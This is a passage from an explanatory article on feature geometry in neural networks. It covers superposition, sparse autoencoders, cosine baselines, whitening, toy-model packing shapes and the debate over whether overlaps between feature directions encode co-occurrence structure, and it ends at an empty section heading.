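# Structure in the overlaps between feature directions in neural networks

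## Feature directions and how their overlap is measured

A neural network turns each input into a series of internal states, each of which is a list of numbers. If a layer holds n numbers, its state for a given input is a point in an n-dimensional vector space, called the layer's activation space. Researchers describe these points in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions an animal" or "is in French". Many features seem to correspond to directions in activation space, so that the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Networks also seem to represent far more features than their layers have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some must overlap. Feature geometry is the study of how these directions are arranged. Its central dispute is whether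 the pattern of overlaps carries information, such as which concepts are subtypes of others, or is only a by-product of fitting many directions into too few dimensions.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A precursor is the word analogy. In the word vectors that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied in 2013, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form that most later work cites. An activation vector h is a weighted sum, h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. Only this sum has to be linear, so xᵢ can depend on the input in an arbitrarily complicated way. One reason to expect such sums is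 that a layer consists mostly of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction.

How far the hypothesis holds depends on the feature, the layer and the data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also discusses a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations) distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers used the probes to identify whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. Some features need more than one direction. Language models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes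 two dimensions. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is therefore false, though the weak form, that some features are, is almost impossible to refute. A cosine between two feature directions is meaningful only if both features pass a test of linearity in the same layer.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions, whose cosines all stay below a small threshold, can grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions, and they showed in small artificial networks that training can produce it. Features in superposition interfere with each other. Feature i is read from h by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ. If the directions have length 1, this returns xᵢ plus a contribution xⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ from every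 other active feature j. For example, a feature of strength 5 whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with wᵢ adds 0.5 to the readout.

Overlap between feature directions is easy to confuse with a neuron responding to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two neurons that each respond to one feature. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and rotating back recovers everything. The paper's definition of superposition, taken from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy.

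### Where the directions come from

In a toy network, the researcher chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights. In a trained language model, both are unknown, so the researcher has to estimate them. One approach starts from labels. To get a concept vector for "animal", a researcher collects the model's vectors for animal words and computes a single vector to represent what they share. The result depends on the word list, and the method finds only concepts that someone thought to name.

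A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the design of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder first computes a strength for every entry,

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + bₑ)ᵢ,

where Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

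ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ….

Each dᵢ, the decoder direction of entry i, is a vector of length 1 and a column of the decoder's weight matrix. Training lowers the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Reducing the distance makes ĥ more accurate, and the penalty makes the SAE use fewer entries at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) evaluates Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models that includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 entries.

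Much of the work on feature geometry uses decoder directions, which are estimates of the network's feature directions. The training objective rewards good reconstructions from few entries, but it does not guarantee that an entry matches a feature of the network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes one mismatch that can occur in some SAEs, where only the entries with the highest strengths stay active. An entry's decoder direction can be correct while the encoder almost never activates that entry, because other entries have higher strengths. A close cosine match with a known feature therefore does not establish that the SAE detects that feature, let alone that the model uses it.

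### Cosines, Gram matrices and maps

The cosine of two vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If two feature directions have length 1, their cosine is the amount that each unit of one feature adds to a readout of the other. How much this interference matters also depends on how often the two features are active together, which the cosine does not measure.

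The Gram matrix of a set of directions contains all their pairwise inner products. If the directions are the columns of a matrix W, the Gram matrix is G = WᵀW. It determines the arrangement of the directions up to rotation and reflection, so in principle it shows any cluster, cycle or tree among them, though not what they represent. In practice, its size is a problem because a dictionary of 16,384 directions has about 134 million distinct pairs. A single-number summary discards most of this information. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, averages each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other direction. This average is a fair measure of crowding, but two dictionaries with the same average can have quite different arrangements.

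Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the vectors on the first two axes gives the two-dimensional view that keeps the most variance. A ring in such a plot shows only how the vectors are arranged in those two dimensions, and the other dimensions may hold most of the variance. PCA also cannot replace an SAE because, as *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) points out, it returns at most as many directions as there are neurons and forces them to be orthogonal, which removes the overlaps being studied.

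UMAP maps high-dimensional data using neighbours instead of variance. It finds each vector's nearest neighbours, then arranges points on a plane so that neighbours stay close. Bricken and colleagues used it to lay out 4,608 features from two dictionaries as a map for readers to browse. Such maps are good for finding possible groups of similar features, but they can't be used to measure those groups, because the groups' sizes and the distances between them depend partly on the settings and a random starting point.

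### Overlap between random directions

The simplest baseline for a cosine between feature directions is the cosine between random directions. Suppose one direction in n dimensions lies along the first coordinate axis, and a second is drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere. The cosine between them is the second vector's first coordinate. Its distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/n. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) concludes more generally that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

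With n = 2048, the width of Google's Gemma 2B model, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.022. A cosine of −0.2 is close to perpendicular, at about 102 degrees, but it lies about nine standard deviations from zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the exact density of a cosine z for a similar purpose. The density is proportional to (1 − z²)^((n−3)/2), which is very nearly a normal curve for large n. The probability of a cosine at least as far from zero as −0.2 is around 10⁻¹⁹.

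That figure applies to a pair chosen in advance. The most extreme pair in a dictionary should have a larger cosine by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 2048 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.13, or nearly six standard deviations. The comparison also assumes that the directions spread evenly over all n dimensions, and real feature directions may not. If they all lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 1/√50, about 0.14, and a cosine of −0.2 would be unremarkable. A cosine nine standard deviations from zero therefore rules out uniform random directions in the full space, but the overlap could still reflect nothing more than unequal use of the dimensions.

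### Coordinates and whitening

The angle between two vectors depends on the units of the axes. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their inner product is then 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.8.

In a neural network, such a stretch can change how the vectors are described without changing the network's output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of a language model. In that step, the model takes the inner product of a vector λ for the text so far with a vector γ for each candidate word (the word's unembedding vector) and converts the results into probabilities. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A preserves the inner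 products, and therefore the probabilities, but can change the cosines among the γ vectors. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it has the same value for both versions, although a penalty on the size of the weights might differ between them.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Every invertible linear map preserves the dimension of the space that a set of directions spans, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, orthogonality and principal components. Training an SAE also depends on the coordinates, because its reconstruction error is a Euclidean distance. Different kinds of vector also change in different ways. Under an invertible linear map A, a displacement v, which is added to an activation, becomes Av, while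 the weights w of a linear probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same readings. For example, if a probe and a displacement are both (1, 1), tripling the first coordinate of the activations turns the probe into (1/3, 1) and the displacement into (3, 1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles between its vectors are facts about that network. They add that any broader claim requires showing that the angles recur across training runs.

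Whitening is the usual attempt to remove the arbitrariness. For a set of vectors with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (the table of how their coordinates vary together), it replaces each vector v with

ṽ = Σ^(−1/2)(v − μ).

The whitened vectors have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, so their coordinates are uncorrelated. For example, if the set consists of the two stretched vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their negatives, the covariance matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Whitening then divides the first coordinate by 3, which makes the two vectors orthogonal again. Whitening would give the same cosines after any other invertible stretch.

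The mean cancels in a difference between two vectors, so the inner product of two such differences u and v after whitening is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Park and colleagues arrive at this formula from the principle that two concepts should have orthogonal directions if either can change without the other, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call an inner product with this property causal. Many inner products satisfy the principle, because it leaves one number per dimension free, and they set all of these numbers to 1.

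After whitening, cosines no longer depend on the coordinates, but they do depend on which vectors are used to compute Σ. Park and colleagues use the whole vocabulary, counting rare words as much as common ones. Whitening can also make random vectors nearly orthogonal, which Lee and colleagues argue weakens some of the evidence for orthogonal concept directions. Findings are more reliable if they hold both with and without whitening, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports for its conclusions about Gemma 2B.

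### Overlap, pattern and use

If a layer with n dimensions represents more than n features as directions, at least two of those directions must overlap, because at most n directions can be mutually orthogonal in n dimensions.

A further question is whether the pattern of overlaps is non-random. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, uses the example of the days of the week. High cosines among the days are not very surprising, but it is interesting that their directions lie on a circle in calendar order. Leaving aside any component that all seven share, evenly spaced directions on a circle have cosines of 0.62 between neighbours, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. Shuffling the names of the days destroys the calendar order but leaves the list of cosines unchanged, so a histogram of cosines cannot show whether the pattern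 is non-random. Testing this requires a null model, meaning a comparison case without the structure in question, such as shuffled labels or an untrained network.

The model uses the pattern only if it affects what later layers compute. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation, which a probe can test, and its use, which researchers can test by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. When Anthropic's researchers raised the strength of an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers turned towards the bridge. This shows that one direction has an effect, but not whether its angles to other directions matter. A pattern in those angles could be real and repeatable but simply left over from the training text, with no later layer using it.

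The literature contains four views of the pattern. The packing view, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, is that overlap is an unwanted result of fitting many features into few dimensions, and that training keeps it low. Prieto and colleagues hold the co-occurrence view, which is that features that appear together in the data get overlapping directions because each then improves the readout of the other, an effect known as constructive interference. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) put forward the hierarchical view in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. On this view, the vector for a narrow concept such as "mammal" is the vector for the broader concept "animal" plus a refinement orthogonal to it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the curved-shapes view, which is that networks represent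 some quantities along curves and surfaces, known as feature manifolds, and that each SAE direction captures only part of such a shape.

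## Overlap as the cost of packing many features into few dimensions

In the packing view, feature directions overlap because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The resulting interference adds errors to the readouts, but if each feature is active on few inputs, the errors are rare, and the benefit of the extra features can outweigh the harm from the errors. This view gives no reason to expect the overlap to carry information.

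### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a small network that makes this trade-off visible. Its input is a list x of feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx, so column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. The network then rebuilds the list with the same matrix:

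x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Entry i of WᵀWx is xᵢ‖wᵢ‖² plus the interference from the other active features. Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. The loss of the linear version behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

with the second sum running over all pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but any overlap raises the second, whatever its sign. The best linear model therefore keeps the most important features, one per dimension, and ignores the rest.

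The ReLU changes the second sum. When feature i alone is active at full strength, its interference with feature j adds Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)² to the loss. A negative overlap adds nothing, because the ReLU replaces the negative readout with zero, and a negative bias does the same for a small positive overlap. Errors from negative overlap appear only when several features are active together.

### Two features in one dimension

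The smallest case has two features, one dimension and W = (1, −1). The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂ and, with zero biases, the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give h = 1 and h = −1, and the model reconstructs both inputs exactly. But (1, 1) gives h = 0, the same as (0, 0), so the model outputs (0, 0) for both, and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart from h alone.

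Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features stored in opposite, or antipodal, directions, when each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both features are active with probability p², and the squared error is then 2, so the average error is 2p². A network that represents only the first feature and always reads the second as 0 has an average error of p, so the antipodal arrangement is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, its average error is 0.0002, 50 times smaller than the single-feature network's 0.01. If the single-feature network instead guesses the mean, p, for the missing feature, its error falls to p(1 − p), and the antipodal arrangement is better only when p is below 1/3.

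The threshold also depends on importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip, so sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). For a second feature a tenth as important as the first, that means p below about 0.09. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each combination of sparsity and importance. Depending on the combination, the network ignored the second feature, represented both in opposite directions, or gave the second feature the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Shi and colleagues add a fourth outcome, which Tom McGrath calculated for the version without biases. When both features are important and often active, both weights can settle near 0.71, so that h represents the sum of the features.

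This example also shows why measuring the geometry cannot replace testing how well the features can be recovered. A linear readout of h explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, because both contribute equally to the variance of h, but the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as p falls. A researcher who used only a linear probe would conclude that the network represents both features badly.

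### Pentagons and other regular shapes

With more features, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the model represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two antipodal pairs. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

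In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31 and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference, but removing the positive interference requires a negative bias. This bias also shrinks the readout of the active feature, so the trained vectors are longer than 1 to compensate. For example, with vectors of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the model returns 1 for a lone feature at full strength and 0 for the other four, but only 0.28 for a lone feature at strength 0.5.

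In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩².

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all others scores 1. The scores clustered at a few values: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions. Each value is the shape's number of dimensions divided by its number of features. Larger arrangements consisted of these small shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, which limits how many features can interfere with any one.

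If all the represented features have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising the loss for one active feature amounts to spreading points over a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel each other would settle on a sphere, and several of the shapes that the features form are known solutions to it. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably depended in part on their particular model. Shi and colleagues describe another toy model, with a quadratic objective, that tends to produce one large block of overlapping features instead of the small shapes found in the ReLU model.

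These shapes carry no information about what the features mean. The 400 features were independent and interchangeable, so any of them could have ended up at any corner. Five such features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and all 12 give the same loss. A ring or triangle of feature directions is therefore weak evidence of meaning unless which features are in it, or their order, also matches something in the world.

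### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. An image with fur probably also has ears and eyes. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues used a single random draw to decide whether all the features in a set were zero. In other experiments, they allowed only one feature in a set to be active at a time.

When there was room, as with two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair were perpendicular. Similarly, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions left no room for perpendicular pairs, and the members of each pair lay side by side in a hexagon. As the features became active more often, from about 5% of inputs upwards, the pairs collapsed one after another, each into a single direction that represented the sum of its two features. Features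 that were never active together had opposite directions.

A calculation with features that are either 0 or 1 explains the first result. Suppose features A₁ and A₂ are always active together, with probability p, and so are B₁ and B₂, independently of the A features. The four features form two antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes. If A₁ is opposite A₂ and B₁ is opposite B₂, the features in each pair cancel whenever they are active, and the average error is 4p. If A₁ is opposite B₁ and A₂ is opposite B₂, errors occur only when both the A features and the B features are active, and the average error is 4p². At p = 0.01, the first arrangement has a hundred times the average error of the second, even though both have the same list of cosines.

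The side-by-side arrangement is harder to describe as pure cost, because when two correlated features cannot be orthogonal, a positive overlap raises the readout of a feature that is active anyway. This is an early case of constructive interference, and it means the original toy model already contained an exception to the rule that training only keeps overlap low.

### Capacity of nearly orthogonal directions

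A toy model with a few hundred features doesn't show whether near-orthogonality is enough in general. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can be. The paper uses the same readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but every feature is either 0 or 1, and the output only has to be positive for exactly the active features. If the directions have length 1, the readout of feature i is xᵢ plus the total interference. A bias close to −1/2 then separates active from inactive features if the interference stays within 1/2 of its average.

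How many features can be active at once depends on how they are chosen. If m features in n dimensions are active independently and with equal probability, their contributions to the interference have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the readout succeeds with high probability for up to roughly n/log m active features. If an adversary chooses the active features, the contributions might all have the same sign, and the limit falls to about √n. The proof for independent features requires that the largest cosine between any two directions be small and that the directions cover all the dimensions about evenly. If the coverage is exactly even, meaning WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the directions form a tight frame.

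One of the paper's examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and every pair has a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7. The readout identifies any three active features, and in an illustration it also identifies a particular set of six. Random directions do almost as well in the worst case. For m random directions in n dimensions, the limit on the number of active features is at least about √(n/log m).

These guarantees are loose at the size of a language model. For 16,384 directions in 2048 dimensions, the theorem for independent features guarantees 90% success only if the largest cosine between directions is below about 0.06, but for random directions it is typically 0.13. Random directions may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Treating the total interference as normally distributed suggests that they could handle about 25 active features at that success rate.

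A better arrangement of the directions would also reduce overlap only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of m(m − n)/n on the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs, which only tight frames reach. In the same example, the bound implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.0207, about 6% below the 0.0221 for random directions. If features were independent, a nearly random arrangement would therefore work almost as well as the best one, which is perhaps the best argument for treating the details of the overlaps as noise.

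Some inputs can be unrecoverable even when the feature directions are well spaced. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane are as far apart as possible, and when only one feature is active, the ReLU readout recovers it exactly. But the three vectors add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active gives the same h as one with no active features. Shi and colleagues use this case to separate geometry from recoverability, because whether the arrangement works depends on which combinations of features occur.

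### Eigenspaces and the causes of overlap

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain why the small shapes appear. The fractions Dᵢ add up to at most the number of dimensions. Across 3,200 toy models with 1024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total came close to that maximum. The paper proves that if the total reaches the maximum exactly, each feature direction lies in a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so they do not interfere, and those within one eigenspace form a tight frame. Antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons are all tight frames.

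A total near the maximum is less surprising in the narrow models, because random directions of equal length would reach about 99% of the maximum with 16 dimensions but only about 67% with 512. The near-maximum total in wide models therefore suggests that training organises the directions, at least in toy models, the only setting in which Ivanov and colleagues verified the result.

The paper gives two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they are rarely active together. In structural interference, the arrangement of the features represents a relationship between them. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. WWᵀ stretches the plane by 3/2 and the perpendicular line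 by 2, so each group of features lies in its own eigenspace.

Any equilateral triangle of unit vectors has the eigenvalue 3/2, even if its three features are unrelated. The spectrum can therefore identify a shape without showing whether it is incidental or structural. It can also merge separate groups, since two such triangles in orthogonal planes share an eigenvalue and therefore an eigenspace.

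### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The capacity theorems support the strongest version of the packing view, that any nearly orthogonal arrangement will do, as a claim about storage when few enough features are active at once. But training does not arrange features arbitrarily, even in the toy model, where correlated features end up perpendicular or side by side and mutually exclusive ones end up opposite.

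The error depends on which features interfere with each other, not only on the total interference on each feature. In both arrangements of A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, every feature overlaps with exactly one other, with a cosine of −1, yet one arrangement has a hundred times the error of the other. The sign of the interference also matters, because when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference it causes but leaves the positive interference.

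The most cautious version is that correlations between features determine everything that matters about how their directions are arranged, and the rest is random. This version is the hardest to refute, partly because "correlations" can mean two things.

### Mendel's objection

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that superposition does not explain how features are placed. His test for understanding an activation space is whether a researcher can describe it to someone else, in concepts they both understand, well enough for that person to build one that works equally well.

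Suppose the researcher has a perfect SAE with 100 million features and an accurate description of each. The researcher sends the descriptions, explains that each activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and adds that any nearly orthogonal directions will do. The recipient then builds a copy of the activation space in which the same features are active on the same inputs. Mendel claims that this copy would contain less relevant information and be less usable by a model. Sending the decoder matrix would fix the copy, but he considers that cheating because the researcher does not understand what the matrix contains. Sending the network's weights would also reproduce the space without explaining it.

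He cites the calendar order of the weekday directions, UMAP maps in which related features lie together, and feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several similar ones. He argues that a map of the directions should look random if the descriptions captured everything important.

A fair version of the test has to let the later layers adapt. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating all the directions is harmless in their model if the readout rotates too, but the same rotation would ruin the output of a fixed readout.

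Placement could still matter after the later layers adapt. For example, a neuron might need to respond to any of 100 animals in a layer with 2048 dimensions. If the animal directions share a component, the neuron can read that component. In the nearly orthogonal copy, it would have to read the sum of the 100 directions, which has a length of about 10. An unrelated feature of strength 1 would then typically add interference of about 0.22, compared with 0.022 when reading a single direction. The copy would still represent every animal, but some computations on it would be noisier. Mendel reports no experiment that measures such a loss, so his claim about usability is a prediction.

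He sees three possible kinds of better theory. There may be no general account, only separate explanations for individual structures such as a circle or a tetrahedron, but a catalogue of common structures would still help. Alternatively, a theory of where features are placed could supplement superposition. His closest example is a tree of features in which the distance between two features reflects how differently later layers process them, though a circle would be hard to explain with a tree.

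The remaining possibility, which Mendel considers quite likely, is that a new theory replaces superposition. He imagines a space in which every sentence is a point and distances match differences in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about boats and sentences about blue things. A clustering method would find both groups, but they would be a consequence of how the space is organised, not its basic parts. If training an SAE is like clustering, SAEs could likewise work well even if directions are not the units in which the network computes. He also warns that text contains far more structure than current models use, so a method may reveal structure that the model does not use.

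### What the correlations fix

The main reply to Mendel is that his researcher could also send the correlations. A full set of correlations determines the arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, so circles and clusters would only be ways of displaying the correlations.

If "correlations" means the inner products between feature directions, the full set is the Gram matrix and the reply is true. But Mendel's point still holds, because the Gram matrix is no easier to understand than the decoder matrix. Mendel was unsure whether a large correlation matrix counts as something he understands.

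If "correlations" means how often features are active together in the data, the reply becomes a substantial claim about training that could be false. The toy model gives it partial support. Its loss depends on W only through WᵀW, so the best Gram matrices depend on the data, the importances and the biases, not on pairwise correlations alone. For example, consider three features at 120 degrees in a plane, each active half the time. If they are fully independent, the average error with zero biases is about 0.56. If exactly two are active on three quarters of inputs, with each pair equally likely, and none on the rest, every pairwise correlation is still zero, but the error is 0.375.

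The overlaps also depend on how often each feature is active. Elhage and colleagues represented five features in two dimensions and varied the frequency of one, while all five remained independent throughout. When that feature was active more often, the other four moved away from it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs that left that feature out. Training did not move easily from one shape to another, so the researchers fit each model several times and kept the best result. A network trained only once may therefore keep an arrangement that no statistic of the data would predict.

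The cautious version of the packing view holds up if it accounts for the full pattern of joint activity, the importance of each feature and the training objective, and if it allows for interchangeable features and imperfect training. It then predicts that overlaps depend on which features occur together, and it disagrees with the co-occurrence view only about whether those overlaps are errors that the network tolerates or help it recover the features.

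## Overlap as a record of which features occur together

Prieto and colleagues argue that the packing view, which treats interference as an error to be kept small or rare, holds only when features are nearly independent. When features regularly occur together, each one is evidence for the others, and overlapping directions add that evidence to the readout. For example, the word "December" in a passage raises the readout of "Christmas". In this co-occurrence view, the pattern of overlaps is a compressed record of correlations in the data.

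In the original toy model, correlated pairs of features lay side by side in a hexagon, which hinted at this effect. Prieto and colleagues explain why the effect was limited there. When the data has only a few separate pairs, every principal component carries a substantial share of the variance, so a network that drops some components can no longer distinguish the two features in a pair. In text, by contrast, a few components capture much of the variation among thousands of words.

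### Signal and interference

Prieto and colleagues use the same autoencoder as the packing experiments. With m features in n dimensions, the readout of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + qᵢ + bᵢ), where qᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ.

The term ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ is the signal and qᵢ is the interference. If the features are sparse and nearly independent, qᵢ is almost unrelated to xᵢ, and the network has to filter qᵢ out, as in the packing view.

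At the other extreme, the m feature values vary in at most n independent ways, which means that their covariance matrix has rank n or less. A network without the ReLU can then reconstruct every input exactly, by making WᵀW the projection onto the principal components of the data. If xᵢ stands for the feature's deviation from its mean, exact reconstruction means that ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + qᵢ = xᵢ, and therefore

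qᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

The interference is now proportional to the signal. If ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.1, a tenth of the feature's readout comes from the feature itself and the rest comes from the other features. Real data only approximate this case, so the interference also contains an error, which shrinks as the first n components explain more of the variance.

### A pair that always occurs together

Suppose two features are always active together, at the same strength x, and the network gives both a weight of 1/√2 in a single dimension. The hidden value is h = √2·x, and each readout is h/√2 = x. Half of each readout comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. The squared weights add up to 1, while two separate directions of length 1 would need a second dimension and a total squared weight of 2.

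This arrangement fails when only one feature is active. If that feature has strength 1, both readouts are 0.5, which is too low for the active feature and a false positive for the other. A negative bias could remove the false positive, but it would lower the correct readout by the same amount, because the hidden value is the same whichever feature is active.

A bias is more useful if the directions are partly separate. Suppose both have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.5, and each readout has a bias of −0.5. When both features are active, each readout is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, because the overlap makes up for the bias. When only one is active, its readout is 0.5 and the other is ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The bias therefore keeps the overlap from producing a readout for the inactive feature, but it also weakens the readout of the active one. This version also saves no weight, since the squared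 lengths again add up to 2.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify overlapping features by the kind of decoder that can recover them. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, one without a ReLU, can recover its value to a stated accuracy. It is in non-linear superposition if some decoder reaches that accuracy but no linear decoder does. The pair that always occurs together is in linear superposition, whereas two rare, independent features in antipodal directions are in non-linear superposition. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder recovers, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than guessing the mean.

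Shi and colleagues show that for m uncorrelated features of variance 1 represented in n dimensions, even the best linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least m − n. The features' R² scores therefore add up to at most n, however the directions are arranged. The total can be higher for correlated features because the value of one helps predict the values of others.

A defender of the packing view could call this ordinary compression by PCA, not superposition. Prieto and colleagues accept the comparison and treat PCA as a form of superposition in which interference reinforces the signal. The dispute is partly about terminology, but PCA and antipodal packing lose different information. PCA loses whatever departs from the main correlations, such as one member of a correlated pair appearing alone. An antipodal pair represents that input perfectly but fails when both features are active.

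### Weight decay and narrow layers

Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks the weights a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if its size helps lower the loss. A network that gives each of m features a direction of length about 1 and filters out the interference has a total squared weight of about m. A projection onto n components has a total of exactly n, because the squared lengths add up to the trace of WᵀW, and the trace of a projection is the number of dimensions it keeps. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and exactly 200. Weight decay therefore favours linear superposition, especially when the layer is narrow compared with the number of features.

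Weight decay alone doesn't produce meaningful overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar toy model on 1,000 independent features, some much more frequent than others, in 10 to 100 dimensions. When they pushed every direction towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features. Under strong weight decay, it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, and these were the most frequent ones. The total squared weight was thus again about n, but it was all in those few features. Weight decay spreads the same total over many overlapping features only if the data contains correlations that make sharing worthwhile.

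### Twelve features on a ring

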